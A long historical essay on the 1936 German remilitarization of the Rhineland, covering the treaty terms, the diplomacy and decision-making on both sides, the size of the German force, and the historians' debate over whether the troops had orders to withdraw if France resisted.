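# The Remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936: a German Gamble, the French Response and the Lesson of an Unopposed Bluff

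## The demilitarized Rhineland and what it protected

On 7 March 1936, Adolf Hitler, in power since January 1933, remilitarized the Rhineland by sending in a small force. Two treaties required Germany to keep this western region free of soldiers and fortifications. The victors of the First World War had imposed the rule in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, and Germany had accepted it again, this time freely, in the Treaty of Locarno of 1925. France protested and took the matter to the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war to settle disputes, but France did not send in troops, and the German force stayed.

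Sakwa, in *The Franco-Polish Alliance and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland* (online 2009), counts the remilitarization among the few real turning points in modern history and notes its reputation as a missed chance to stop Hitler. The British historian Watt, in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (1956), also sees a turning point, but only in hindsight. At the time, the issue violently split opinion in both France and Britain. How good the chance was depends partly on what France stood to lose and what the treaties entitled it to do in response.

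### The treaty terms

The demilitarized zone covered all German land west of the Rhine, up to the borders with France, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. This included Aachen, Trier and the river cities of Cologne, Coblenz and Mainz. The zone also included a 50-kilometre strip along the east bank, with Düsseldorf, Frankfurt and much of the Ruhr, Germany's great coal and steel district. Further south, where the Rhine forms the border between France and Germany, the zone consisted only of the eastern strip. The whole area remained German and under German civil government, but the army had to keep out.

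Article 42 of the Versailles treaty barred Germany from keeping or building fortifications in the zone. Article 43 banned armed forces, "either permanently or temporarily", along with manoeuvres and any permanent works for mobilization. Article 44 made a violation "in any manner whatever" a hostile act against all the signatory powers, but did not oblige any of them to respond.

For some years the Allies enforced the rule even in minor matters, according to the US State Department's notes in the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*. In 1924 the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied diplomats supervising the treaty, decided to tell Germany that the presence of army musicians in the zone broke Article 43. In 1929 it got Germany to agree to reduce certain railway lines to a single track and to shorten or remove 13 ramps.

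France had wanted more than this. In 1919 its negotiators asked for a German frontier that ended at the Rhine, with Allied troops on the bridges. Britain and the United States refused to put millions of Germans under a separate state that most of them would have hated. They instead offered a demilitarized zone, a temporary occupation, and a promise from both countries to help France if Germany attacked it. The US Senate never took up the American promise, and the British one, which depended on it, lapsed too, so France had given up the Rhine frontier without getting the alliance that was supposed to replace it.

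The Locarno treaty filled part of the gap. Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy agreed it in October 1925 (Office of the Historian, *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*). Germany and its two western neighbours promised not to attack each other, and all five states guaranteed the frontiers and the observance of Articles 42 and 43. Britain and Italy were only guarantors, since neither had a frontier at stake. Because Germany had negotiated as an equal, a later German government could less easily dismiss the zone as a term dictated to a beaten country. In May 1935 Hitler told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he would fulfil the Locarno obligations as long as the other parties did.

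The guarantors' obligations depended on the kind of breach. Ordinarily the injured state would complain to the Council of the League, and the guarantors had to help once the Council had found a breach. Article 4 also required them to help at once, before any finding by the Council, in the case of a "flagrant violation" of the promise not to attack or a "flagrant breach" of Articles 42 or 43. This applied only if the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and immediate action was necessary because troops had crossed a frontier, fighting had broken out, or armed forces were assembling in the zone. The treaty does not define "flagrant", and its grammar leaves it unclear whether the victim or the guarantor was to "satisfy itself" that these conditions held.

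France's freedom to act depended on almost the same words. It had promised not to invade Germany, and could treat a flagrant breach of the zone as grounds for self-defence only if the breach amounted to unprovoked aggression and the assembly of troops made immediate action necessary. A German army massing opposite Belgium would have met that test, but a few battalions moving into old barracks, well back from any frontier, were a much harder case. In *France's Fence*, an article of spring 1936, the British major-general Temperley maintained that any assembly of armed forces in the zone was itself an act of aggression. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which lists the two as separate conditions. The British had reason to like a slow procedure, since, as Watt points out, Locarno was as much a barrier to another French march into the Ruhr, like the one of 1923 over unpaid reparations,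 as it was to Germany.

These ambiguities hardly mattered while Allied soldiers occupied the Rhineland. The Versailles treaty provided for a fifteen-year occupation, with the Allies leaving one part after five years, another after ten and the rest at the end. They could stay longer if the guarantees against German aggression still looked insufficient. The occupation ended early, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)*. The Allies cleared the Cologne area in January 1926 and the Coblenz area in late 1929. The remaining French troops left on 30 June 1930, about four and a half years ahead of schedule, under an agreement that France, Britain and Belgium had made with Germany alongside a new reparations settlement.

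### What the empty zone was worth

From 1930, then, the emptiness of the zone had to protect France by itself. Among other things, it gave France time, which mattered because Germany had the larger population to draw on and French mobilization was comparatively slow. As long as the zone stayed empty, Temperley explains, the German army could not use the region's dense network of military railways to bring its divisions up to the frontier. It would have had to assemble much further back, along a line from Cassel to Würzburg, and the first battles might then have taken place on German soil. According to Parker's *The First Capitulation* (online 2011), remilitarization moved the areas where Germany could concentrate an attacking army forward by about a hundred miles. The zone was no obstacle to aircraft, as Temperley admits, and motorized troops could cross it quickly, but he still thought the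 delay a "priceless gain".

Parker adds that remilitarization advanced the line that the German army could defend, and for eastern Europe this was the more serious change. France had signed a political agreement with Poland in February 1921 and later a similar one with Czechoslovakia. Both countries lay on the far side of Germany, so the only large-scale help a French army could give them was to attack Germany from the west. While the zone was demilitarized, the French could enter the Rhineland and threaten the Ruhr without first breaking through a fortified line, while most of the German army was busy in the east. Once Germany had garrisons and fortifications along its western border, a fraction of its army might hold the French off while the rest dealt with Poland or Czechoslovakia.

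The negotiators at Locarno deliberately kept this option open. According to *Locarno 1925*, a study by Foreign Office historians, they redrafted the pact so that France could take military action against Germany if the League decided to respond to a German attack on Poland or Czechoslovakia. This supports Sakwa's view that the fate of the zone affected the "very foundations" of the Franco-Polish alliance.

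The argument is strong geographically, but it assumes that the French army meant to advance through the Rhineland, and there were reasons to doubt this well before 1936. In 1929 France began building the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along its north-eastern frontier, and Watt thinks that the French military had "written off" the Rhineland by about then. Temperley puts the cost of the fortifications at some £35 million. A country spending that much on fixed defences was not obviously preparing to march to Cologne, and the governments in Warsaw and Prague could see this too.

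The arrangement was also one-sided, since France kept its side of the border armed. Temperley thought the French could have offered a matching zone years earlier, and that this would have reconciled the Germans to theirs. By 1936 the French forts stood too close to the frontier for France to make such an offer.

### Bluff, fait accompli and resolve

An empty zone is weak because an army can enter it without meeting any troops, so the side that objects has to start any fighting. Such a move is called a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact". One side takes something by surprise, and the other must either use force to undo it or accept it. A man does the same when he moves his garden fence a metre onto his neighbour's land while the neighbour is on holiday, leaving the neighbour to tear it down or accept a smaller garden.

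A bluff is an act meant to make an opponent believe that one is stronger, or readier to fight, than one is. Someone who has no dog but hangs a "beware of the dog" sign on the gate is bluffing. Bluffs and faits accomplis often go together, but either can occur without the other. The sign is a bluff but takes nothing from anybody, and a man who puts up a fence on his neighbor's land isn't bluffing if he is willing to fight the matter in court.

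Whether a fait accompli lasts depends a good deal on the resolve of the side that has lost something, meaning its willingness to accept the losses that fighting over the issue would bring. Resolve differs from strength, because a state with a very large army may still decide that a strip of land is not worth a war. It also varies from one issue to the next. Nobody can observe resolve directly, so other governments judge it partly by what a state has fought for before. The expectations they form this way are the state's reputation for resolve. France's eastern allies had every reason to care about French resolve, since their safety depended on what France would do for them.

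A government can mislead others about its strength, its readiness to fight or its aims, and each must be judged on different evidence. Foreign spies can count regiments and aircraft, though perhaps inaccurately. Readiness to fight may be recorded only in secret orders, or may depend on one man who has not yet decided. Aims are harder still to check because they concern what the government will want next. A ruler who garrisons a border province may care about the province itself, or he may want a secure frontier behind him for a war elsewhere. Exaggerating strength or readiness is bluffing and makes a government look more dangerous, while lying about aims usually serves to make it look harmless. A government can do both at once by threatening war over one demand and swearing that it will be the last.

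### Europe at the start of 1936

By January 1936 the states that might have defended the zone were on poor terms with one another. An Australian official paper, DFAT's *Memorandum prepared for Delegation to Imperial Conference* (1937), describes Germany at that time as rearming "at full speed", Italy as hostile to Britain, relations between Britain and France as "severely strained", and the United States as strictly isolationist.

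Hitler had made German rearmament public in 1935, when he announced an army of 36 divisions in defiance of Versailles, but it was still unfinished. In the spring of 1936, Temperley expected the 36 divisions to be ready and fairly well equipped in about two years, after which France would face a much stronger army than its own and the gap would keep widening. By that estimate, France could resist more easily in 1936 than at any later date.

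The Locarno powers had fallen out over Italy's invasion of Abyssinia, today's Ethiopia, in October 1935. The League responded with economic sanctions, which Britain supported. France stalled because it did not want to drive away Italy, a guarantor of Locarno and, in Watt's judgement, the only effective counterweight to Hitler in central Europe. The affair deepened the British cabinet's distrust of France and of the League. By January 1936, Italian newspapers, prompted in part by Mussolini and his circle, were still hinting that Italy might abandon Locarno.

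In Paris, Pierre Laval's government fell that same month when the Radical-Socialist party withdrew its ministers. Albert Sarraut formed a caretaker cabinet to last until the spring elections. His foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, already expected a German move into the zone and asked other governments what they would do. According to *European Affairs*, a newspaper report of January 1936, he raised the possibility that Germany would reoccupy the empty barracks with Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary. Eden reportedly replied that this would breach Locarno even if no German soldier crossed the frontier, and that France could then invoke the treaty. The report is second-hand and does not mention whether Britain would regard such a breach as flagrant, which was the most important point.

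According to Watt, the other soundings were not much more encouraging. Britain declared that it would honour its Locarno obligations. Poland gave no definite answer. Belgium asked to end the formal contacts between the Belgian and French general staffs, which dated from 1920, because Flemish opinion would not otherwise accept Belgian rearmament. Flandin did reassure Rumania and Czechoslovakia, and he told everyone that France would resist.

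France concluded a treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union in May 1935. The French had first proposed a regional pact for eastern Europe that would include Germany, but turned to a bilateral treaty after Germany objected to any scheme of more or less automatic military help. Under the treaty, France and the Soviet Union would consult if a European state threatened either of them, and would aid each other against unprovoked attack, within the rules of the League. Germany argued that the treaty could apply only to a war against Germany and was therefore incompatible with Locarno. The Office of the Historian records that Britain, Italy and Belgium all considered this argument in the summer of 1935 and rejected it. The British and Italian views carry more weight because, as guarantors, both countries would have owed Germany their help against a French attack. The German government noted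 their view but said it disagreed.

So Germany could still raise the complaint when the treaty came up for ratification. Flandin brought the treaty before the French Chamber of Deputies on 11 February 1936, and the deputies approved it on 27 February by 353 votes to 164. During the debate the German government issued communiqués accusing France of "encirclement" and of a "flagrant violation of the treaty of Locarno".

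## The German decision and the force that marched

Germany's leaders all wanted German soldiers back in the Rhineland, but they disagreed about when to send them. The army thought it needed the railways on both sides of the Rhine to grow to 36 divisions (Shore, 2021, *What Hitler Knew*). But the generals thought Germany was still too weak to risk a French attack, and Hitler at first had spring 1937 in mind. Ulrich von Hassell, the German ambassador in Rome, recorded this in notes quoted at length in *Frankreich und die Remilitarisierung des Rheinlandes* (Giro, 2005).

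### Why 1936 and not 1937

By February 1936 Hitler had decided that the French vote on the Soviet treaty gave him the occasion he needed, and he explained his reasoning to Hassell. Waiting might not help, he argued, because the other powers were also getting stronger, the Russians above all. For the moment the Soviet Union wanted quiet in the west. Britain was militarily weak and busy with other problems, France was divided, and many people in both countries disliked the Soviet treaty. He did not expect a military response. He thought economic sanctions were possible, but that the smaller states that had to take part had grown tired of them.

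The generals' best argument for delay was that the German army would be much larger in a year or two, and Temperley, on the British side, estimated the same. Hitler was thinking more about diplomacy, where time might work against him. According to Giro, he feared that the Abyssinian crisis would soon end, and with it the quarrel that kept Italy apart from Britain and France. His fear was reasonable, since the war did end that May.

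Hitler also wanted the Soviet treaty to be ratified. When Hassell discussed it with him, Hitler refused to send warnings to Paris and London that might have stopped the ratification, and Hassell concluded that he wanted to use it as a basis for his own action. The foreign ministry had meanwhile arrived at a milder plan. Wolz (2016), in *Das Auswärtige Amt und die deutsche Entscheidung zur Remilitarisierung des Rheinlands*, finds from the ministry's drafts that its diplomats were at first ready to keep Locarno. They came to doubt it after Germany left the League and rumours spread of a military alliance between Britain and France. When they failed to get the other powers to modify it, they prepared to cancel it by political means. Hitler decided to combine the cancellation with a military operation.

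Hitler also spoke openly to Hassell about domestic motives. Germany was short of foreign currency and raw materials, rearmament was a burden on the population, and a success abroad would distract people from these problems. Shore doubts that this weighed much, because a forced retreat would have made the regime less popular. But this objection holds only if Hitler thought a retreat likely, and he had told Hassell that he did not expect France to march. The domestic gain may well have been an added benefit of a move he wanted to make anyway.

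### From the first soundings to the orders of 2 March

Early in February, after the opening of the Winter Olympics, Hitler took the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, aside and told him that he would occupy the Rhineland the following month. Blomberg later said that he had almost fallen into the snow with fright. Hitler's adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, dated the decision to 12 February, and Watt accepts that date. Neither date can mark a final decision, because Hassell found Hitler still undecided in mid-February, and the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, noted in his diary shortly before the march that Hitler had not made up his mind.

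Hitler approached Italy first, because it was a guarantor of Locarno and might use a crisis to reconcile with Britain and France. On 14 February he summoned Ambassador Hassell to Munich. Hassell saw Mussolini in Rome on the 18th, reported to Hitler in Berlin, and saw Mussolini again on the 22nd. Hassell asked whether Italy would stand aside if France and Britain felt obliged, as Locarno powers, to act against a German reaction "of whatever kind" to the ratification of the Soviet treaty. Mussolini twice confirmed that it would.

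In Giro's version, the question mentioned neither troops nor the Rhineland, and Watt thinks it left the Italians completely unaware of the plan. They could have guessed it, though. A press message from Rome of 24 February, printed in the New Zealand Herald's *Germany and the Pact*, reported Hassell's return from Berlin and an impression that Italy, while under sanctions, would not join Britain and France if Germany broke its undertakings about the demilitarized zone.

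At home Hitler heard mostly warnings. Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, respected the French army and thought the move premature. Blomberg and Werner von Fritsch, the army's commander-in-chief, shared his reservations and told Hitler to be prepared to withdraw if France retaliated. Germany had brought back conscription only a year earlier. Reports from their military attachés made the generals more anxious. Kühlenthal, the attaché in Paris, wrote barely two weeks before the march that France and Britain might conclude a military agreement at any time. He saw serious danger in any German action in the zone, above all west of the Rhine.

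Accounts differ on which civilian leaders favoured the move. According to a 1955 U.S. Naval Institute article, Goebbels and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, supported it, while the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, opposed it. Shore concludes the opposite. In his account, Goebbels advised waiting until the French Senate had also ratified the Soviet treaty. The Polish ambassador in Berlin, Józef Lipski, found Göring "visibly terrified" during the crisis, and Göring told him that Hitler had acted against the generals' advice. Shore has the better evidence on Goebbels and Göring, since he relies on Goebbels's diary and on a diplomat who spoke to Göring at the time, but Neurath's attitude is harder to establish.

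On 2 March Hitler called his chief advisers together and fixed the operation for Saturday, 7 March. The same day Blomberg sent secret orders to the heads of the army, navy and air force. He called the date only "Z-day" and promised to specify it later.

Hitler wavered again on 5 March. According to Watt, he imagined that an indiscretion in Berlin had warned Britain and France and that they were about to take diplomatic action. In a violent scene with Joachim von Ribbentrop, his personal adviser on foreign affairs and Neurath's rival, he talked of postponing the march or calling it off. Hossbach later claimed to have talked him out of these fears. Hitler was afraid of losing surprise. If Paris and London had issued a public warning first, he would have had to defy it or back down before any troops had moved.

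He need not have worried, because although many people in France expected a German move, they did not know the day. At 9.45 on the morning of 7 March the French intelligence service was still passing on two reports from police sources, one dating the occupation to 12 or 15 March and the other to 1 April. The correct news came from a Paris newspaper's correspondent in Berlin.

Hitler told his full cabinet of the decision only on 6 March. He invited no discussion, advised the ministers to keep their nerve, and predicted that the other powers would respond only with paper protests.

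### What Hitler knew about France

Hitler's prediction was right but had no firm information behind it. The embassy in Paris had given Berlin conflicting reports. The ambassador, Roland Köster, believed the French would not support a military operation beyond their borders. He also passed on a remark Laval had supposedly made to a German journalist, suggesting that France would not fight without Britain. In February, however, the chargé d'affaires, Dirk Forster, reported that Flandin had spoken of mobilizing if there were a flagrant breach. At a meeting that month, Hitler asked Forster whether he could guarantee success. Forster said he could not, and by his own account found Hitler agitated and sarcastic.

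Giro also collects unconfirmed stories about what Germans had heard of French and British intentions. In one, the French socialist leader Léon Blum carelessly let Germans know that the French army had given up its offensive plans. In another, a French nobleman who admired Hitler passed on to Germany a remark by General Maurin, the war minister, that France would probably do nothing. The French ambassador in Berlin, André François-Poncet, suspected that British visitors such as Lord Londonderry had told Nazi leaders how little Britain cared about the zone. Giro thinks these stories could not have removed the uncertainty in Berlin.

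Shore argues that better information existed and that Neurath probably kept it to himself. In January 1936 Gottfried Aschmann, head of the foreign ministry's press division, reported what he had learned from Montigny, a French deputy close to Laval. Montigny said that French politicians no longer regarded a German reoccupation as an automatic cause of war and wanted the general staff to judge the matter first. Some staff officers thought that motorized armies had made the zone more a matter of German self-respect than of military importance, while others would accept remilitarization only if France first reorganized and strengthened its frontier defences. For the present France was "neither ready nor willing" to go to war over remilitarization without hesitation. Montigny added that there need be no great danger if Germany avoided a provocative build-up near the border.

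The report reached Neurath, but Shore has found no document showing that Neurath passed it to Hitler. Shore infers that Hitler never saw it from his questions to Forster and the hesitation that Goebbels noted. He suggests that Neurath withheld the report to protect and strengthen his own position. Neurath was fighting off Ribbentrop and the Nazi party, and in June 1934 the regime had murdered conservatives as well as Nazis, which showed how little protection high office gave. If Neurath urged the march and France attacked, Hitler would blame him whatever his sources, but if France did nothing, advice given without a source would make him appear to have exceptional political insight.

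This is possible but unproven, and Shore admits that he cannot be certain. Neurath could have told Hitler about the report in an unrecorded conversation. Hitler's nervousness does not prove much either, because the report was hardly reassuring enough to end it. Montigny was a single deputy, he described a general staff that had not agreed on anything, and Laval's government fell that month. The report showed that French leaders were hesitant in January, but not what a different cabinet would do in March.

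The evidence that Neurath encouraged Hitler is somewhat stronger. Paul Schmidt, the foreign ministry's chief interpreter, testified at the Nuremberg trials that Neurath alone in the ministry had assured Hitler that France was weak. Neurath replied that he had not known of the plan until a week before the decision. This is hard to believe, because in December 1935 he had told the British ambassador that the zone would end if Britain moved its air bases closer to the continent's western borders. The traditional picture of a cautious Neurath depends mainly on one memorandum, in which Hassell wrote that Neurath shared his objections to acting before the ratification was complete. But according to the same memorandum, Neurath did not expect the French to march and did not voice his objections to Hitler. So Hitler probably had a confident opinion from his foreign minister, but no reliable knowledge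 of French intentions.

### The force

Blomberg's order of 2 March listed the parts of the force but gave no total. Army units, mainly from three corps, were to move into permanent garrisons on the Rhine and east of it. One infantry battalion was to go to each of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, all west of the river. The air force was to station one fighter squadron near Cologne and another near Coblenz, and to place anti-aircraft guns at or near the towns with the most important Rhine bridges. The first wave, including the three western battalions, was to reach the Rhine valley at noon, and the rest were to follow within 24 hours.

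The order also brought the Landespolizei in the zone, armed state police who lived in barracks, under the army. Since 1933 Blomberg had secretly given some of them military training and weapons. Giro cites the French military attaché's figure of about 30,000 men. According to Robert O'Neill, cited in the U.S. Army Military History Institute's bibliography *Reoccupation of Rhineland, 7 Mar 1936* (2012), they became four infantry divisions at noon on 7 March. At 30,000 men, the divisions would have averaged 7,500 each. The U.S. Naval Institute's article treats 35,000 men as the equivalent of two divisions, or 17,500 each, so by that standard the new divisions would have been less than half full.

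Most accounts agree on 19 battalions of regular infantry, but they disagree about the artillery. Giro counts 13 artillery battalions (*Abteilungen*), as does the U.S. Naval Institute. The French writer Benoist-Méchin counts 13 batteries, and some accounts mention 30 artillery units. A battalion contained several batteries, so 13 battalions had several times as many guns as 13 batteries. Benoist-Méchin or his source may have mistaken one kind of unit for the other.

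The head counts differ more widely, mainly because writers count different troops. The note to a photograph in German History in Documents and Images' *Wehrmacht Units Occupy the Demilitarized Rhineland Zone*, for instance, gives a figure of about 30,000 soldiers marching in. The French attaché gave the same figure for the police who were already there.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | The three battalions sent to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, rounded up |
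| 20,000 | Probably the regular infantry and artillery, without the police |
| 30,000 | All the soldiers who marched in, according to German History in Documents and Images; the police alone, according to the French attaché |
| 35,000 | Soldiers and armed police together, according to Watt; soldiers alone, according to the U.S. Naval Institute |

Giro puts the three western battalions at no more than 800 men each, or 2,400 in total. At the same strength, 19 battalions would have about 15,200 men, and the artillery could bring the total to around 20,000. Watt's 35,000 would then include about 15,000 police, only half the French attaché's figure. If all 35,000 were soldiers, the infantry and artillery must have brought many more men than this calculation allows. The figures cannot all be right, and the battalion count is a safer guide than any of the totals.

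Shore mentions additional soldiers who posed as members of Nazi organizations on training exercises. The U.S. Naval Institute estimates that the army increased the force to about 100,000 within a few weeks by absorbing the police, the labour corps and paramilitary groups. Even that was far below the 265,000 that French intelligence reported on the first day.

### Making the move look peaceful

Blomberg told the services to preserve the "peaceful character of the operation". They were not to recall men on leave, which also helped secrecy, since men hurrying back would have attracted attention. They were to take no military security measures without his express orders, and he alone would decide on countermeasures if the other Locarno powers began military preparations. Marching orders were to go out as late as possible, and local officials, the police and even the Nazi party were to hear nothing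 about billets before eight o'clock that morning.

Officially, the troops were only returning to towns where German soldiers had been garrisoned before the First World War. The French consul-general reported that they waited on the east bank at Cologne until Hitler told the Reichstag at midday that they were crossing the bridges. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the military command barred its troops from a strip about eight miles deep along the French and Belgian borders. This is hard to reconcile with the garrisons at Aachen and Saarbrücken, which are both closer to a border than that.

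The government managed the press just as carefully. It flew journalists from Berlin to the Rhineland after telling them they were going to Hamburg for the launch of a ship, and did not let them telephone from the airfield. The propaganda ministry told newspapers to avoid a "martial" tone, to leave out scenes of people singing about defeating France, and not to list the units involved. According to the French consul-general, a cameraman in Bonn had to ask bystanders to cheer.

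A few days later the war ministry wanted newspapers to point out that a harmless battalion training recruits in Saarbrücken faced French troops of every kind, but without suggesting that Germany felt weak or had "cold feet". The German press was therefore playing down the size of the force, so if Germany was bluffing, it was bluffing more about its readiness to fight than about its numbers. François-Poncet was not persuaded that the occupation was merely symbolic, because he thought the return to the old garrisons throughout the zone showed that the Germans meant to stay.

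Hitler had also been preparing French opinion. On 21 February he told the French journalist Bertrand de Jouvenel that he wanted friendship with France, and a Paris newspaper printed the interview on the 28th, the day after the Chamber approved the Soviet treaty. François-Poncet thought Hitler might have hoped to prevent the vote, or to soften the shock of the coming move into the Rhineland. Giro finds the second explanation more likely, because the Germans were in no hurry to have the interview published. When François-Poncet asked Hitler on 2 March how the two countries might become closer, Hitler promised detailed proposals soon.

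On the morning of 7 March, Neurath gave the ambassadors of the Locarno powers a memorandum that announced the occupation and set out a peace plan. Germany offered France and Belgium a new demilitarized zone on both sides of the frontier and a 25-year non-aggression pact, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. The Netherlands could join the pact. Germany also proposed an agreement in western Europe against surprise air attacks and separate non-aggression pacts with its eastern neighbours. It would return to the League, expecting that it might in time recover some colonies and that the League's Covenant would be separated from the Versailles treaty. At noon Hitler told the Reichstag, in the translation in Langworth's *Churchill and the Rhineland*, "We have no territorial claims to make in Europe."

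The plan offered little that was both new and acceptable to France. The Maginot Line already ruled out a demilitarized zone on both sides of the frontier. The 25-year pact resembled Locarno, down to the two guarantors, but without the restriction on German troops that Hitler had just broken. The air agreement was meant to appeal to Britain, which had wanted one throughout 1935, although in December Hitler had told the British ambassador that such multilateral agreements were worthless. Shore also cites a report from Hassell to Neurath that Hitler did not intend to rejoin the League. Later in March, when Blomberg proposed a conciliatory reply to the British, Neurath objected and tried to keep Germany out of any settlement that would make its existing borders permanent.

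## Whether the troops had orders to withdraw

France could still have answered the German peace plan by sending in its army. According to a popular story, the German troops would then have withdrawn, because they had orders to do so. EBSCO's *German Troops March into the Rhineland*, an online reference article, states that Blomberg ordered them to withdraw immediately if the French advanced across the border. History Learning's *Rhineland 1936*, a page of school history, goes further, stating that the generals were to order a retreat at any sign of a forceful French response.

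If the German troops had orders to withdraw, France could have restored the zone by marching in, probably without a battle. If they did not, a French advance would have meant shooting, and the scale of the fighting becomes important.

The story also confuses three things: an order to leave without a fight, a plan to fall back to a prepared line while resisting, and Hitler's possible private readiness to give way. Troops ordered to resist as they fell back would not have had orders to go home, even if Hitler had already decided to give way.

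### What the order told the troops to do

Blomberg's order of 2 March is the obvious place to look for an instruction to withdraw. The copy initialled by Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, became evidence at the Nuremberg trials. According to the trial transcript on the history website PHDN (1945), the prosecutor introduced it on 27 November 1945 and read out the first two paragraphs, which declare Germany's obligations in the zone obsolete and announce the surprise move. He skipped the rest, including paragraph 7 on the French response, describing it as detailed military orders. The US government printed a full translation in 1946, and Harvard Law School's copy of the order (1936) uses that text.

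In paragraph 7, Blomberg reserved "the right to decide on any military counter-measures" if the other Locarno powers responded with military preparations, such as massing troops behind the border. If an enemy violated the frontier "with offensive intent", the troops were to follow their "instructions for taking up position and battle orders", and the paragraph does not require them to ask Blomberg first.

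The order contains no instruction to withdraw. It contradicts the History Learning version, since French preparations alone were to trigger no action until Blomberg had decided. It also makes the EBSCO version unlikely, because troops meant to withdraw at once would hardly need instructions for taking up position. But the order does not reproduce those instructions, which could in theory have provided for a retreat. It also does not explain who was to judge whether French soldiers crossing the border had offensive intent.

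The order also left Blomberg free to choose a withdrawal himself if the French began to prepare, but he had apparently not decided what he would do. In paragraph 8, written five days before the march, he asked the heads of the services to suggest, as soon as possible, what measures to take in the "first critical stages" if neighbouring states were seen to be preparing. He did make sure that the command posts of all three services could start working day and night at short notice from eight o'clock that morning.

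### A line to fall back to

Watt, the historian who did most to settle the matter, at first believed that the troops had orders to withdraw. In his 1956 article he wrote, without giving a source, that they "were to withdraw again" if the French acted. Ten years later he argued the opposite in a note, "German Plans for the Reoccupation of the Rhineland". According to Giro's summary of the note, Watt relied mainly on the instructions that Blomberg and Fritsch issued on 2 and 3 March. If an enemy attacked across the frontier, the troops were to hold the occupied zone and stop the advance. If the French threatened to force their way over the Rhine, the troops were to fall back to a defensive line and remove the bridges and anything else that could help an army cross.

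The line ran along the Roer, a small river east of Aachen, then along the Rhine and the Black Forest. Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken lay in front of it. Cologne, although mostly on the west bank of the Rhine, lay behind the Roer. Other accounts put the line further back. Hossbach recalled a plan to withdraw the troops behind the Rhine if the French attacked, and the British historian Norman Gibbs describes the Germans concentrating at the bridgeheads on the east bank.

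In either version the German army would have stayed inside the demilitarized zone, which extended east of the Rhine. If it had retreated to the river, France would have gained the west bank, but German troops would still have been violating the treaty. In the winter of 1931–32, before Hitler came to power, junior sections of the army's disguised general staff had already planned to hold at least the eastern strip of the zone if the French tried to reoccupy it, by arming the police and the Nazi stormtroopers.

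The three western battalions were the most exposed. According to James Emmerson, who wrote one of the few books on the crisis, they were to take up prepared positions and hold them for as long as they could rather than flee. The German military historian Wilhelm Deist adds that they were to fight alongside a reinforced frontier guard, using barriers prepared in advance. Behind them, Emmerson writes, the army gathered strong units between Frankfurt, Coblenz and Karlsruhe to stop a French army from joining the Czechs along the river Main.

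The best witness for the other side is Bernhard von Lossberg, a staff officer who later became a general. He wrote in his memoirs that the battalions near the border had orders to *ausweichen* (give way or get out of the way) quickly if the French marched in. Giro argues that this need not have meant leaving the Rhineland, and he is probably right, because a battalion delaying a much larger force has to keep moving back. The word could describe either a fighting withdrawal or an order to leave, but only a fighting withdrawal is consistent with the instructions of 2 and 3 March.

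Later historians have mostly sided with the position Watt took in 1966. Gerhard Weinberg called the supposed withdrawal order a "tactical defensive move" and found no provision for returning to the positions the troops had held before 7 March. Deist dismissed as legend the idea that the three battalions would have left without a fight. Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, also concludes that the German army never received an order to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted strongly.

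Lemay also rejects the legend that Hitler acted against the will of his generals. In his view, they had been asking for remilitarization since the end of 1933. Their warnings in February 1936 concerned the timing. They wanted the zone remilitarized, so they are less likely to have planned to withdraw at the first challenge.

Deist bases part of his case on a directive Blomberg issued in October 1933, after Germany had left the League of Nations and the Disarmament Conference, in case other countries responded with sanctions. Blomberg wrote that the government was willing to offer local armed resistance to any hostile advance, whatever the chances of military success. On its own, the directive is weak evidence for March 1936, because Germany had no regular troops in the zone when Blomberg wrote it. Together with the orders of 2 and 3 March, it suggests that resisting a French advance had been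 German policy for over two years.

Hermann Göring reportedly told his interrogators after the war that the army had no orders to withdraw if the French intervened, and that Hitler was determined to go through with the operation. As head of the air force, Göring was one of the three men to whom Blomberg addressed his order, so he was in a position to know. But he was also boasting. He mocked the nervous generals and suggested leaving them at home in a war, although the Polish ambassador had found him terrified during the crisis. His denial adds a little to the evidence of the written orders, but would be weak evidence on its own.

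### Hitler's 48 hours

The best-known evidence for the withdrawal story is a remark by Hitler that the interpreter Paul Schmidt reported in his postwar memoirs. According to Schmidt, Hitler called the 48 hours after the march the most nerve-racking of his life and said that if the French had marched in, the Germans would have had to withdraw in disgrace, because their forces were too weak for even moderate resistance. The English version, "with our tails between our legs", is a loose translation of the German *mit Schimpf und Schande*. Schmidt gave no date for the remark but claimed to have heard it more than once, even during the war.

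A second witness, the Austrian chancellor Kurt von Schuschnigg, reported a similar remark from 12 February 1938, when Hitler was bullying him at Hitler's mountain retreat in Berchtesgaden, Bavaria. According to Schuschnigg's 1946 book, Hitler said that he had risked a great deal in the Rhineland with a handful of battalions, and that a French advance would have forced him to retreat. Because two listeners reported much the same words, Hitler very probably did talk like this.

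It is less certain that he was telling the truth. He wanted Schuschnigg to believe that Austria could expect no help from France, and a story about France failing to act even when Germany was weak supported that. He could also take more credit for his nerve if the danger had been great. Max Domarus, who edited Hitler's speeches, distrusts such recollections in general because Hitler was always calling something the hardest or most daring decision of his life. Domarus thinks Hitler worried much less in March 1936 than after leaving the League in 1933, because by 1936 he had seen plenty of French weakness.

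Several witnesses describe Hitler as very nervous. On 5 March he was thinking of calling the operation off, and he asked Hossbach whether he could still stop the troop movements and how long he could put off deciding. The Berlin correspondent of the French weekly *Candide*, who watched him address the Reichstag on 7 March, thought he was frightened by his own audacity.

Others give more extreme accounts. Hans Bernd Gisevius, an official who later joined the resistance, claimed that Hitler broke down in tears shortly after announcing the march and nearly recalled the troops. The diplomat Erich Kordt, another opponent of the regime, also described him as close to a breakdown and at times convinced that all was lost. Both men wrote after the war and had little reason to portray Hitler kindly. The French journalist Geneviève Tabouis reported in 1938 that Hitler had promised to kill himself if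 France took counter-measures. Giro dismisses this, noting that she offers no evidence and that her book puts the march in the wrong year.

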